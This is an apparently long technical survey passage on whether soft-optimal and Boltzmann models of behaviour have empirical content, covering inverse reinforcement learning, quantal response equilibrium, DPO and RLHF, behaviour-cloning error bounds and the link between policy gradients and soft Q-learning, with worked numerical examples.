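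The model fits best at θ = 0.067, which gives probabilities of 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26. The KL divergence of the observed frequencies from these is 0.28, compared with 0.30 from a uniform guess, so knowing the prices barely improves the fit. Allowing θ to be negative would not help, because the model would then predict that the diner orders the dish at 12 most often.

An unrestricted reward fits the diner's choice probabilities exactly. The theorem gives rewards of log 0.2 = −1.61 for the cheap dish, log 0.7 = −0.36 for the dish at 8 and log 0.1 = −2.30 for the dish at 12. The dish at 8 is therefore worth 1.25 more than the cheap one, and the dish at 12 is worth 0.69 less. The fit could not have failed, so it is no evidence that the diner is soft-optimal.

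Some classes of reward fall in between. Suppose the diner has an ideal price b and the reward is −c(price − b)². This also fits exactly, with b = 8.1 and c = 0.13, and again the fit is no evidence, because two parameters are matching two free frequencies. If the restaurant then adds a dish at 7, the ideal-price model predicts that the diner will order it 37 per cent of the time, whereas the unrestricted reward gives no prediction because it has no entry for the new dish.

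Over many decisions, a common restriction is to let the reward depend only on the state and not on the action. Writing the theorem's formula for two actions a and b in the same state, and subtracting, gives

τ log( π(a|s)/π(b|s) ) = γ Σ_s′ [P(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,b)] v(s′)

When the reward cannot depend on the action, the agent can prefer one action to another only because of where it leads. If two actions lead to the same states with the same probabilities, the agent must take them equally often. A commuter who can reach the same platform through two doors, but uses the left one nine times in ten, contradicts the model. If the reward could depend on the action, the model could fit this behaviour by assigning a higher reward to using the left door.

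Comparing the number of free parameters with the number of free probabilities shows roughly how much each class can rule out. The Pittsburgh taxi model gives an idea of the sizes for a single destination:

| What the modeller fits | Free numbers for n states and k actions | Pittsburgh roads |
|---|---|---|
| Reward linear in d features | d | 22 |
| Reward on states only | n | about 300,000 |
| Full policy | n(k − 1) | about 600,000 |
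| Reward on states and actions | nk | about 900,000 |

Only the reward on states and actions has enough parameters to match every policy, and it has more parameters than the policy itself. The 22 weights can match only a very small fraction of conceivable driving patterns, so their good route predictions were some evidence for the model. The number of parameters is only a guide, because the form of the reward also matters. For example, forcing θ to be positive rules out some behaviour without changing the number of parameters.

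Requiring the reward to stay fixed over time also restricts which policies can be soft-optimal. Suppose an agent has two actions in each of n states, and stops after ten decisions. Its policy can change as the end approaches, so the policy has 10n free probabilities, while a fixed reward has only 2n numbers. Cao and colleagues note that an arbitrary policy may then fit no fixed reward. If a fixed reward does fit, and the actions have sufficiently varied effects, that reward is unique up to an added constant.

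*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) states that fitting a class of policies by maximum likelihood is the same as inverse reinforcement learning over the rewards τ log π for π in that class. Conversely, with unlimited data, inverse reinforcement learning over a class of rewards is the same as maximum likelihood over the soft-optimal policies of those rewards. The two methods differ in which classes are natural to write down. It is easy to require a reward to be linear in a few features, or independent of most of them, but it would be hard to state the same requirement directly in terms of action probabilities.

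### Known payoffs and unrestricted errors

Experimental economists, by contrast, pay their subjects, so they usually take the rewards as known and ask what pattern of errors explains the choices. Their standard tool is quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. It modifies the Nash equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's expected payoff from each action receives a random error, and the player takes the action with the highest total. Each player's expected payoffs must be calculated from the probabilities with which the others actually choose.

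As in Rust's model, independent double exponential errors give each player a Boltzmann policy, here over expected payoffs. Economists call this version logit. Researchers have since used the idea in reinforcement learning. In *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) consider a team whose members maximise a shared reward plus entropy. They prove that when no member can gain by changing its policy alone, each follows a Boltzmann policy over soft action-values that are averaged over its teammates' actions.

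Quantal response equilibrium fits laboratory data so much better than Nash equilibrium that some economists proposed it as the new benchmark. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, asked how impressive that fit was. They proved that for any finite game, and any behaviour that gives every action positive probability, some distribution of errors makes that behaviour a quantal response equilibrium. This holds even if the errors must average zero and be independent across actions, as long as their distributions may differ between actions. It also holds if every action's error must have the same distribution, as long as the errors may be correlated.

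*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) shows how errors that average zero can make a person choose a payoff of 1 over a payoff of 2 in 90 per cent of cases. The better option has no error. The error on the worse option is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. When the error is +2, the worse option appears to be worth 3, so the person chooses it over the option worth 2.

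The construction with identical distributions is neater. Draw a number uniformly between 0 and 20 and use it as the error on the better option. For the worse option, add 2 to the same number and, if the result exceeds 20, subtract 20. Both errors are now uniform between 0 and 20. But the worse option's error is larger by 2 whenever the number is below 18, which is 90 per cent of the time. (Both errors average 10 here, and subtracting 10 from each makes the averages zero without affecting the choice.)

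Cao and colleagues' theorem fixes the form of the errors and lets the reward vary, whereas Haile and colleagues do the reverse. Letting either one vary freely is enough to fit practically any behaviour, so a test needs some restriction on both.

In practice, nearly everyone assumed logit errors, and Haile and colleagues agree that this can restrict behaviour a great deal. If two players have three actions each, a logit equilibrium confines the choice probabilities to a set of curves, and along each curve one probability determines the rest. How much this excludes depends on the game. In one game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, each player has an action that becomes very unattractive once the opponent sometimes errs. If players almost never take that action, as many theories predict, the logit model can match essentially any split between the other two, as long as the better one is at least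 as common. A good fit in that game therefore supports little more than the idea that people prefer better actions. Researchers also tended to estimate a new β for every version of a game. In 2002, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey tested whether a single error distribution could account for a whole experiment, and rejected that hypothesis.

Haile and colleagues recommend comparing behaviour across games while assuming that the distribution of errors stays the same. Under that assumption, raising one action's expected payoff while the others stay unchanged never makes a player less likely to take it. Goeree and colleagues restrict the choice rule directly, requiring it to be continuous, to give every action some probability, and to raise that probability when the action's own payoff rises. They also require better actions to be more probable than worse ones, which excludes both of their rigged examples.

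*Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie, 2024) reports a test of this kind. Subjects played matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, with payoffs that varied from game to game. The analysis assumed that each subject's utility for money and distribution of errors stayed the same across games, but did not assume a shape for either. Under these assumptions, the test rejected quantal response for 30 per cent of subjects, compared with 70 per cent under conventional assumptions, which included logit errors and indifference to risk.

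The test could still reject quantal response under the flexible model, and did so almost every time for simulated players who reason only a fixed number of steps about their opponents. The drop from 70 to 30 per cent therefore suggests that many of the rejections were due to the logit form or the assumed attitude to risk, rather than to the idea of noisy best response. Compared with logit errors, the estimated errors were more often very small or very large, and less often moderate. They also did not average zero. Subjects tended to choose whichever action appeared at the top of the screen, and a model that assumed independent errors centred on zero would have had to account for this tendency in some other way.

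### Separating goals from irrationality

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat both a person's reward and their errors as unknown. They describe the person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer knows the policy π and tries to infer both R and p.

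For any policy π and any reward, some planner maps that reward to π, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π. This argument assumes the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so observing more of the same behaviour cannot identify the reward. Observing the person in other environments can identify the reward when the planner is known, but not when the planner is arbitrary, because an arbitrary planner can do something different in each environment.

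The natural response is that such planners are absurd and that we should prefer a simple explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something, and argue that this makes matters worse. They list three degenerate explanations of a policy:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner returns π regardless.
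- The person's reward is 1 for whatever they do and 0 for everything else, and they greedily maximise it at each step.
- The person's reward is −1 for whatever they do and 0 for everything else, and they greedily minimise it.

Any pair that explains the policy also generates it, so a program for the pair can hardly be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each degenerate pair adds only a few lines to that shortest program, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. This is true even if the shortest program for a person's policy works by representing their real goals and biases, because a degenerate pair can include that whole program and add that the person wants nothing.

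A sensible explanation must also specify which part of the program is the goal and which part is the mistake. Every explanation has a counterpart that predicts the same behaviour, in which the person has the opposite reward and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. Reversing both signs adds only a few symbols to the program, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish someone who wants to be healthy from someone who wants to be ill and consistently fails.

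Part of this argument is informal, because the results hold for "reasonable" programming languages and nobody has managed to define "reasonable". Complexity depends on the language, and one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. But an objector would need a reason to prefer that language, and that reason would itself be an assumption about what people want.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about goals or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. They point out that people routinely judge each other to be irrational and often agree, so people must share such assumptions. Soft-optimality at a known temperature is a normative assumption that fixes the planner. It excludes the mirror image because it implies that someone who takes an action more often must value it more. An observer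 who adopts it therefore assumes in advance that a repeated choice reflects a preference and not a repeated mistake.

### Training a language model without a separate reward

Engineers have made the link between rewards and policies into a training method. A language model is a policy that gives a probability to each response y to a prompt x. The usual way to train one on human preferences starts with people choosing the better of two responses. Engineers fit a reward model to these choices, on the assumption that people prefer y to y′ with probability

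σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, the softmax function for two options. The second stage trains the language model to maximise this reward minus τ times its KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The best policy for the second stage is

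π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = τ log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + τ log Z(x)

This is Cao and colleagues' formula for a single decision, with a reference policy added and τ log Z(x) in place of v. Because τ log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels when people compare two responses. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used this in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to avoid training a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, substitutes the log-ratio for the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to predict people's choices. They say it works without "reinforcement learning or loss of generality".

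That is correct if the policy is unrestricted, but a real network can express only some policies, and therefore only some log-ratios. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the expressible reward that best predicts the comparisons in the data, weighted by how often each pair occurs. In one example, three responses have true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each response has probability one third. Raising the first response relative to the third always lowers the second.

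Suppose nearly all the data compare the first response with the third. People prefer the first 73 per cent of the time, and with τ = 10 DPO matches this by setting θ to 0.1. This lowers the probability of the second response, which is the best one, from 0.33 to 0.30, and the average reward from 2 to 1.97. Two-stage training on the true reward would have set θ to about −0.05 and raised the average to 2.02. Comparing the first two responses more often would fix the problem, but more of the same data or better optimisation would not, because the example already assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

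Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number for each response in the training data, so that the model can fit preferences that its policy cannot express. They limit these numbers to changes in reward that would not alter the result of two-stage training, at least for small changes in the policy. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and tested it on the MMLU-Pro exam questions. The model answered 25 per cent correctly before training, 27 per cent after DPO and 39 per cent after AuxDPO.

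The reward model can be the weak part instead. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares two-stage training with DPO, assuming unlimited data. If both the reward class and the policy class are large enough, the methods do equally well. If only the policy class is too small, two-stage training does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better, because it learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available. If only the reward class is too small, DPO does at least as well and sometimes better, because it never uses the reward model. This case is realistic, since engineers have trained a 175-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. When both classes are too small, either method can do better.

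With limited data, a small reward class can be an advantage if it contains the true reward. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only k of d possible features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity achieves an error of order (k log d)/n. For 5 relevant features out of 1,000, ignoring constants, these are 1,000/n and about 35/n.

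Even an unrestricted reward cannot represent every set of pairwise preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time, and B to C 73 per cent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward exceeds B's by 1 and B's exceeds C's by 1, so people must prefer A to C 88 per cent of the time. If they prefer it only 73 per cent of the time, no reward fits, even though the majority preferences still give the order A, B, C. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this failure with triangle-curl, which sums the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, then averages the square of that sum over all triples. In this example the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Triangle-curl is zero exactly when some reward fits. A larger network can express more rewards, but it cannot reduce the part of the error that comes from triangle-curl.

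### Is soft-optimality an empty assumption?

The case for calling it empty has three premises:

1. Every policy that gives each action some probability, and depends only on the state, is soft-optimal for some reward.
2. The modeller has no grounds for excluding that reward.
3. An assumption that is compatible with all behaviour has no content.

Cao and colleagues prove that a reward always exists for one policy in one environment, but a single reward may not be able to explain several sets of choices. In Wills and colleagues' triangle, for example, people choose from overlapping pairs and no reward fits. There may also be no fitting reward when the reward must stay constant over a fixed number of decisions, or when it must explain behaviour in two environments.

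The usual reply to the argument is that the reward cannot be chosen freely. Every reward class that people find useful is restricted, for example to 22 features of a road, to the money in an experiment or to what a network of a given size can compute. An unrestricted reward has more unknowns than the policy, so there is no benefit in inferring it.

This reply is right, but it depends on the modeller keeping the restriction. When the price model fails to fit the diner's choices, the modeller can give up the softmax or add a feature for how good the food is, and most would add the feature. A modeller who keeps adding features until the model fits ends up with the unrestricted reward again, usually without noticing. Haile and colleagues suggest that researchers in their own field simulate the range of behaviour a model could have produced before interpreting a good fit, and the same check applies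 here. The price model could have produced only a narrow band of frequencies for the diner, while the unrestricted reward could have produced any.

Unrestricted soft-optimality is compatible with all behaviour, but it still has content because it implies something about rewards. If a diner orders the dish at 8 most often, soft-optimality implies that the diner values that dish most. The diner may order it out of habit and enjoy the dish at 5 more. An unrestricted soft-optimal model would still predict the orders perfectly, but anyone who used it to choose the diner a birthday meal would wrongly pick the dish at 8.

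## What a directly parameterised policy assumes

A directly parameterised policy can record that the diner orders the dish at 8 in 70 per cent of cases without implying that he enjoys it most. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) therefore call a cloned policy a descriptive model in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, and they list behaviour cloning among the methods that do not assume purposeful behaviour. The agent that an imitation learner copies is usually called the "expert", but Foster, Block and Misra (2024) stress in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the expert can follow any policy and need not be optimal.

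A directly parameterised policy describes behaviour without assuming that it is optimal. It does assume that the policy class contains a policy close to that behaviour, and that the data cover the states that matter.

### The policy class and the data

Suppose a modeller sets the preference for each dish to −θ × price. The modeller no longer claims that the diner wants to save money, but the formula is the same as in the price-based reward model, so the predictions are just as poor.

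A full table of preferences can express any policy that depends only on the current state, but it gives no information about states missing from the data. A neural network does make predictions for those states, because it produces similar outputs for similar inputs. Those predictions are good only to the extent that the states it treats as similar call for similar actions.

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, divide the shortfall between a learned policy and the expert's into three parts. Optimisation error comes from an imperfect search within the policy class, and finite-sample error comes from having too few demonstrations. Misspecification error arises when the class does not contain the expert's policy, and neither more computation nor more data removes it. Misspecification is common in practice. For example, a self-driving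 car may not recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to at a junction, and a robot's joints may not allow the movements a person demonstrates.

### Three states that look alike

Sutton and Barto's chapter *Policy Gradient Methods* uses a small problem to show how restricting the policy class changes the best available behaviour. An agent starts at the left end of a corridor of three states, and the exit is beyond the right end. Each step gives a reward of −1. Moves work normally in the first and third states, except that going left in the first state has no effect. The middle state reverses them, so "right" moves the agent left. An agent that could tell the states apart would choose right, left, right and leave in three steps.

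This agent can't tell them apart, because its features are the same in every state. Its whole policy is one number, the probability p of going right. The values of the three states satisfy

v₁ = −1 + p v₂ + (1 − p) v₁

v₂ = −1 + p v₁ + (1 − p) v₃

v₃ = −1 + (1 − p) v₂

and solving them gives

v₁ = −(4 − 2p) / (p(1 − p))

If p = 1, the agent moves back and forth between the first two states forever. If p = 0, it never leaves the first. The best choice is p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59, which gives a value of about −11.7.

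A method based on action-values can't distinguish the states either, so it has only one value for right and one for left. If the agent always takes the action with the larger value, p is 1 or 0 and it never gets out. A common remedy, ε-greedy, is to choose at random with a small probability ε. With ε = 0.1, p is 0.95 or 0.05, and the policy's value is −44 or −82 respectively. More accurate action-values would not help, because they only determine which of these two policies the agent follows.

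A softmax over the values can produce intermediate probabilities, but the result depends on the temperature and on how the agent estimates the values. Suppose it uses one-step estimates, as SARSA does, adding each reward to its current estimate for the next action. The value of right then exceeds the value of left by exactly 1/p, and the policy settles where

τ log( p/(1 − p) ) = 1/p

At a temperature of 0.5, the agent goes right 90 per cent of the time and needs about 25 steps. At a temperature of 1, it goes right 78 per cent of the time and needs about 14 steps. It reaches the best probability of going right only at a temperature of about 4.9, and the estimates do not indicate that this temperature is the right one.

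The softmax does better if the agent averages the whole future reward that followed each action. The averages for the two actions are equal at the best p, since otherwise shifting probability towards the better action would improve the policy. A softmax gives equal values equal probabilities, so it can't settle exactly at 0.59 at any positive temperature. But at a temperature of 1 it settles at about 0.56, where the expected reward is almost as high. The corridor is therefore a stronger argument against greedy choice than against Boltzmann policies.

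With a directly parameterised policy, the agent needs only a gap of 0.35 between its two preferences, and training on reward can adjust that gap without regard to either action's value. The resulting policy is the best in its class, but it takes nearly 12 steps when 3 would be enough.

A directly parameterised policy also need not be optimal for any reward that an observer would consider. Suppose the observer can tell the states apart and assumes that the agent receives a fixed negative reward per step. No Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal agent with that reward would go right 59 per cent of the time in all three states, because favouring right in the middle state would mean preferring the first state to the third, which is next to the exit. By Cao and colleagues' theorem, the policy is soft-optimal for a reward of log 0.59 for going right and log 0.41 for going left. But that reward favours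 going right whether or not it brings the agent closer to the exit.

Copying an expert who can see more than the learner causes a similar problem. If the expert demonstrates right, left, right, two thirds of the recorded moves are to the right. Behaviour cloning in the restricted class then sets p to 2/3, and the copy needs 12 steps on average, however many demonstrations it is trained on. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the general case, in which the learner's inputs differ from the expert's and unobserved factors influence the demonstrations. Cloning may then perform worse than the expert.

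### Finding the best policy in a class

In larger problems, even finding the best policy in the class can be difficult. For policies trained on reward, Agarwal and colleagues give bounds that depend on a distribution mismatch coefficient. This is the largest ratio, over all states, between the share of time an optimal policy spends in a state and the share of training episodes that start there. If an optimal policy spends 10 per cent of its time in a state where only 0.1 per cent of episodes start, the coefficient is at least 100. Agarwal and colleagues prove that methods that only follow the gradient of expected reward cannot avoid some such dependence, even with the exact gradient.

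Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, studies learners that seek the best policy in a class without assuming that the class contains an optimal one. He constructs problems in which a single distribution of states covers everywhere the policies go, yet any such learner needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Methods that learn values can exploit this kind of coverage, given suitable assumptions about the values. Avoiding those assumptions can therefore make exploration much harder.

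### Whether a policy is simpler than its values

One argument for parameterising policies directly is that a policy can be simpler than its action-values, because choosing an action requires knowing only which one has the highest value. A thermostat's policy might be to turn on the heating below 20 degrees, whereas the value of doing so also depends on the price of fuel and the coming weather. Sutton and Barto give Tetris as an example where the policy is simpler, but say that in other problems the action-values are simpler.

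Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the gap can be very large. In their example, the state contains a logic circuit and the outputs of the gates evaluated so far. Each action evaluates a gate, and the agent earns a reward if the circuit's final output is 1. A good policy is to pick any unevaluated gate whose inputs are known, which requires only a simple check. But the value of the starting state depends on the final output, so computing it requires evaluating the whole circuit. A neural network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can represent the policy, but it cannot represent the values if evaluating a circuit is hard to do in parallel, as computer scientists widely believe.

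The same paper has an example where the policy is as hard to compute as the values. The agent receives a logical formula and can either give up immediately for a reward of 0.5 or try to find an assignment of true and false that satisfies it, for a reward of 1. The right first move depends on whether such an assignment exists, and deciding that is a standard NP-complete problem.

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, find a similar difficulty when the state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Each step moves the digits one place to the left, and the reward is roughly the first digit. The agent can flip the digit H + 1 places along, where H = 1/(1 − γ), and should do so whenever that digit is 0. The optimal action therefore alternates over 2^(H+1) intervals as the state increases. For a discount factor of 0.9, that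 is 2,048 intervals, although three straight-line pieces are enough to describe how each action changes the state. Even a policy that earns 92 per cent of the best possible reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H.

Dong and colleagues also point out that with two actions, a greedy policy has at most twice as many pieces as the action-values it comes from. By this measure, the values can be much more complex than the policy but never much simpler. A network that can represent action-values can also represent a nearly greedy policy, by scaling up those values and using them as preferences. This concerns only what a network can represent, and the values may still be easier to learn.

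In all three constructions, the reward and the rules of the environment are simple. A short reward function can therefore describe behaviour that no small policy network can express, as long as the modeller can solve the decision problem to work out the predicted behaviour. This is a reason to infer rewards when the agent plans well. It is a weaker reason when the agent is a person facing a problem like the logical formula, since the person can't compute the optimal choice either.

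### How errors grow in behaviour cloning

Suppose a policy trained to copy an expert makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000 in the states that the expert visits, and an episode lasts 100 steps, each worth a reward of up to 1. If the policy recovered from each mistake at once, it would lose about 0.1 per episode. But a mistake may lead to states that the expert never visited, where the policy has learned nothing and may earn no further reward. If it earns nothing after its first mistake, the expected loss is about 5, because the chance of a mistake in an episode is about 10 per cent and the mistake comes, on average, halfway through. Doubling the episode length roughly quadruples this loss.

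Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the general bound in 2010. If H is the number of steps and R is the largest possible total reward, the loss is at most of order R × H × (error rate per step). When each step is worth up to 1, R equals H and the bound grows with H². Ross and Bagnell gave a three-state example in which the loss is this large.

Foster and colleagues showed that the bound is too pessimistic about what a learner ends up with. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and its policy belongs to a class Π of |Π| policies. If behaviour cloning maximises the log-probability of n demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

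8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The bound has no separate factor of H, so with a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 14 per cent of R, however long the episodes are.

The improvement comes from considering whole episodes. The copy and the expert visit the same states until they first disagree, so the loss is at most R times the probability that they ever disagree. Mistakes scattered thinly over many episodes can cause a large loss, but they are easy to detect. In the example, about one demonstration in ten would contradict the copy, so the chance that none of 50 demonstrations would do so is less than 1 per cent. When mistakes are concentrated in a few rare episodes, they are harder to detect, but each of those episodes can lose at most R. The older argument combined the large loss from scattered mistakes with the difficulty of detecting concentrated ones.

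The result also depends on the policy using the same parameters at every step, as neural networks usually do. If each step has its own policy, log |Π| grows with H and the quadratic growth returns. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using experts trained by reinforcement learning. As episodes became longer, the copy's loss as a share of total reward stayed about the same for the robot and fell slightly in the Atari game.

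An expert that acts randomly is harder to copy. When each step is worth up to 1, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the total loss below a fixed amount can grow with the square of the horizon, H². Foster and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in general, even if the learner can ask the expert what it would do in new states. The bound is much better when the expert randomises mainly among actions of similar value, because confusing those actions loses little reward. A Boltzmann agent at a low temperature fits that description, unlike an agent whose erratic habits lose a lot of reward.

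The argument about first disagreements also requires the copy to match the expert exactly, which is impractical for continuous actions such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves lower bounds on the error of behaviour cloning in that setting, which hold for demonstrations of any length.

### When the class does not contain the expert

Foster and colleagues' main bounds assume that the policy class contains the expert. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, doubt that this is realistic for human experts, whose behaviour can change over time, be irrational or depend on things the state leaves out. If the assumption fails, behaviour cloning may not even choose the best policy in its class.

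In this example, a commuter passes 100 junctions on each trip. On 99 days in 100, he turns left or right at random with equal probability at each junction. On the other day there are roadworks, which the model can observe, and he turns left every time. The class contains two policies. Policy A matches his behaviour exactly on ordinary days but gives left turns a probability of 0.01 when there are roadworks. Policy B gives left turns a probability of 0.6 at every junction on every day.

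Compared with a perfect model, A loses 100 × 4.6 units of log-probability on a day with roadworks, or 4.6 per trip on average. B loses only 2.5 per trip. Behaviour cloning with unlimited data therefore selects B, even though A would have been right on 99 days in 100. On an ordinary trip, B turns left about 60 times when the commuter turns left about 50 times. With one junction per trip, selecting B would do little harm, but over 100 junctions its small errors add up to clearly different driving.

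Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, analyse this effect in general. They measure the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when two policies produce the same distribution of episodes. With unlimited data, the distance between the copy and the expert satisfies

D²(copy, expert) ≤ C × min_π D²(π, expert)

where the minimum is over the policy class. For behaviour cloning, C can grow in proportion to H, even when every policy in the class gives every action a reasonable probability. Any method that fits the policy one step at a time has the same weakness in the worst case. Their proof of that uses an example in which the best policy's squared distance from the expert is only 2^−H, so it doesn't show that such methods usually do badly.

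The ρ-estimator keeps C constant. It compares policies on whole episodes and limits how much any one episode can count against a policy, so the rare roadworks would not rule out A. But it is impractical to compute for large policy classes. Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can keep C constant for policies that apply a softmax to a weighted sum of features.

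These are worst cases, and results in practice can be much better. Language models learn to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which is a form of behaviour cloning. Moulin and colleagues note that these models perform well even though human writers probably don't belong to any reasonable policy class.

Their own method, SPOIL, drops the assumption about the expert and instead assumes that the action-values of every policy are weighted sums of known features. It can then come within ε of any expert's performance using on the order of 1/ε² samples. This suits problems where the environment is well understood but the expert is not.

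Espinosa-Dice and colleagues let the learner practise in the environment, and they define the best imperfect copy by its performance under a reward class 𝓡:

π* = argmin_π max_{r∈𝓡} [ J(expert, r) − J(π, r) ]

Here J is the expected total reward, and the minimum is taken over the policies available to the learner. For example, a humanoid robot that can't jump high enough to dunk a basketball should learn a layup instead of a failed dunk. The copied actions alone don't show this, because the layup is better only if it matters whether the ball goes in.

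The reward class 𝓡 determines which differences from the expert count as errors. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that if 𝓡 contains every reward up to some limit, and the state records the whole history, the worst-case loss is proportional to the total variation distance between the two distributions of episodes, so every difference in behaviour counts. If 𝓡 contains only rewards for scoring, a robot imitating a player can ignore how he holds his elbows.

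## How the two kinds of policy learn

An agent that learns from rewards, without demonstrations to copy, can improve its behaviour in two ways. It can estimate the value of its actions and apply a softmax to the estimates, or it can adjust its action preferences directly, making an action more likely when it turns out well. These two methods are the same procedure under some conditions, but under others they learn at very different speeds and end with different policies.

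### The policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods move the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Take a single decision with a preference θ(a) for each action and an expected reward J = Σₐ π(a) r(a). Raising θ(a) slightly raises π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers every other probability π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Adding up the effects on J gives

∂J/∂θ(a) = π(a) (r(a) − J)

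The difference r(a) − J is the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the agent's average choice. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Softmax policy gradient methods can take exponential time to converge*, give the version for many decisions:

∂J/∂θ(s,a) = d(s) π(a|s) A(s,a) / (1 − γ)

Here A(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) is the advantage, and d(s) is the discounted share of time the agent spends in state s.

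An agent rarely has access to its exact advantages, so it learns from sampled actions and rewards. In the simplest version, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward R. It raises the preference for a by η(1 − π(a))R and lowers the preference for every other action b by ηπ(b)R, where η is the learning rate. On average, this step follows the gradient of expected reward. If a neural network produces the preferences, that gradient is the average of R ∇log π_θ(a), where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the network's parameters θ.

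### When the two updates coincide

Schulman and colleagues showed that a value learner can follow this gradient exactly. Their argument is easiest to see for a single decision, with an entropy bonus in place of their KL penalty. Let Q_θ(a) be the learner's estimate of each action's reward, and let v = τ log Σ_b exp(Q_θ(b)/τ). The Boltzmann policy for these estimates gives each action the probability exp((Q_θ(a) − v)/τ), so

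Q_θ(a) = v + τ log π_θ(a)

Any change in the estimates is therefore a change in v, a change in the policy, or both. The learner reduces its average squared error:

L = ½ E[ (Q_θ(a) − R)² ]

Hold fixed the frequencies with which the agent samples its actions, and substitute for Q_θ:

∇L = E[ (τ ∇log π_θ(a) + ∇v) (v + τ log π_θ(a) − R) ]

Now multiply out. The average of ∇log π_θ(a) under the policy itself is zero, so v drops out of the terms that contain it. Those terms reduce to −τ∇J_τ, where J_τ is expected reward plus τ times entropy. In the terms with ∇v, the average of τ log π_θ(a) is minus τ times the entropy, so the second bracket averages v − J_τ. The result is

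∇L = −τ ∇J_τ + (v − J_τ) ∇v

Reducing the squared error thus moves the policy up the gradient of the soft objective and moves v towards the policy's current score.

For example, suppose two actions have rewards 1 and 0, the temperature is 1 and both estimates start at 0. The policy then chooses each action with probability 0.5, so J_τ is 1.19 and v is 0.69. The error gradient raises the first estimate at a rate of 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged because it is already correct. The policy-gradient term contributes +0.25 to the first estimate's rate and −0.25 to the second's, while the value-fitting term contributes +0.25 to each.

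The same calculation works for a sequence of decisions, with rewards collected over several steps, if the learner treats its targets and the distribution of states as fixed and three other conditions hold. The objective must include the entropy (or a KL penalty) of later decisions as well as the present one, at the same temperature as the policy. The actions must come from the current policy, because otherwise ∇log π_θ(a) does not average to zero. The policy-gradient method must also fit a value function, with 1/τ times as much weight on that term as on the policy term.

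Schulman and colleagues tested the equivalence between soft Q-learning and policy gradients on Atari games, using A2C, a policy-gradient method that trains one network to output both a policy and state values. At the usual temperature of 0.01, the theory requires a weight of 100 on value fitting, whereas A2C normally uses 0.5. A weight of 100 made both methods unstable, but at 0.5 their learning curves were almost identical in most games. Soft Q-learning also worked without two common aids to stability and exploration, a delayed copy of the network for computing targets and a schedule of purely random moves.

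The Q-learner in this comparison used the same network as A2C, with each action-value defined as V + τ log π, and learned only from its current behaviour. The experiment supports the equivalence for that design, but provides little evidence about ordinary Q-learning, which takes a maximum instead of a log-sum-exp and often learns from old data.

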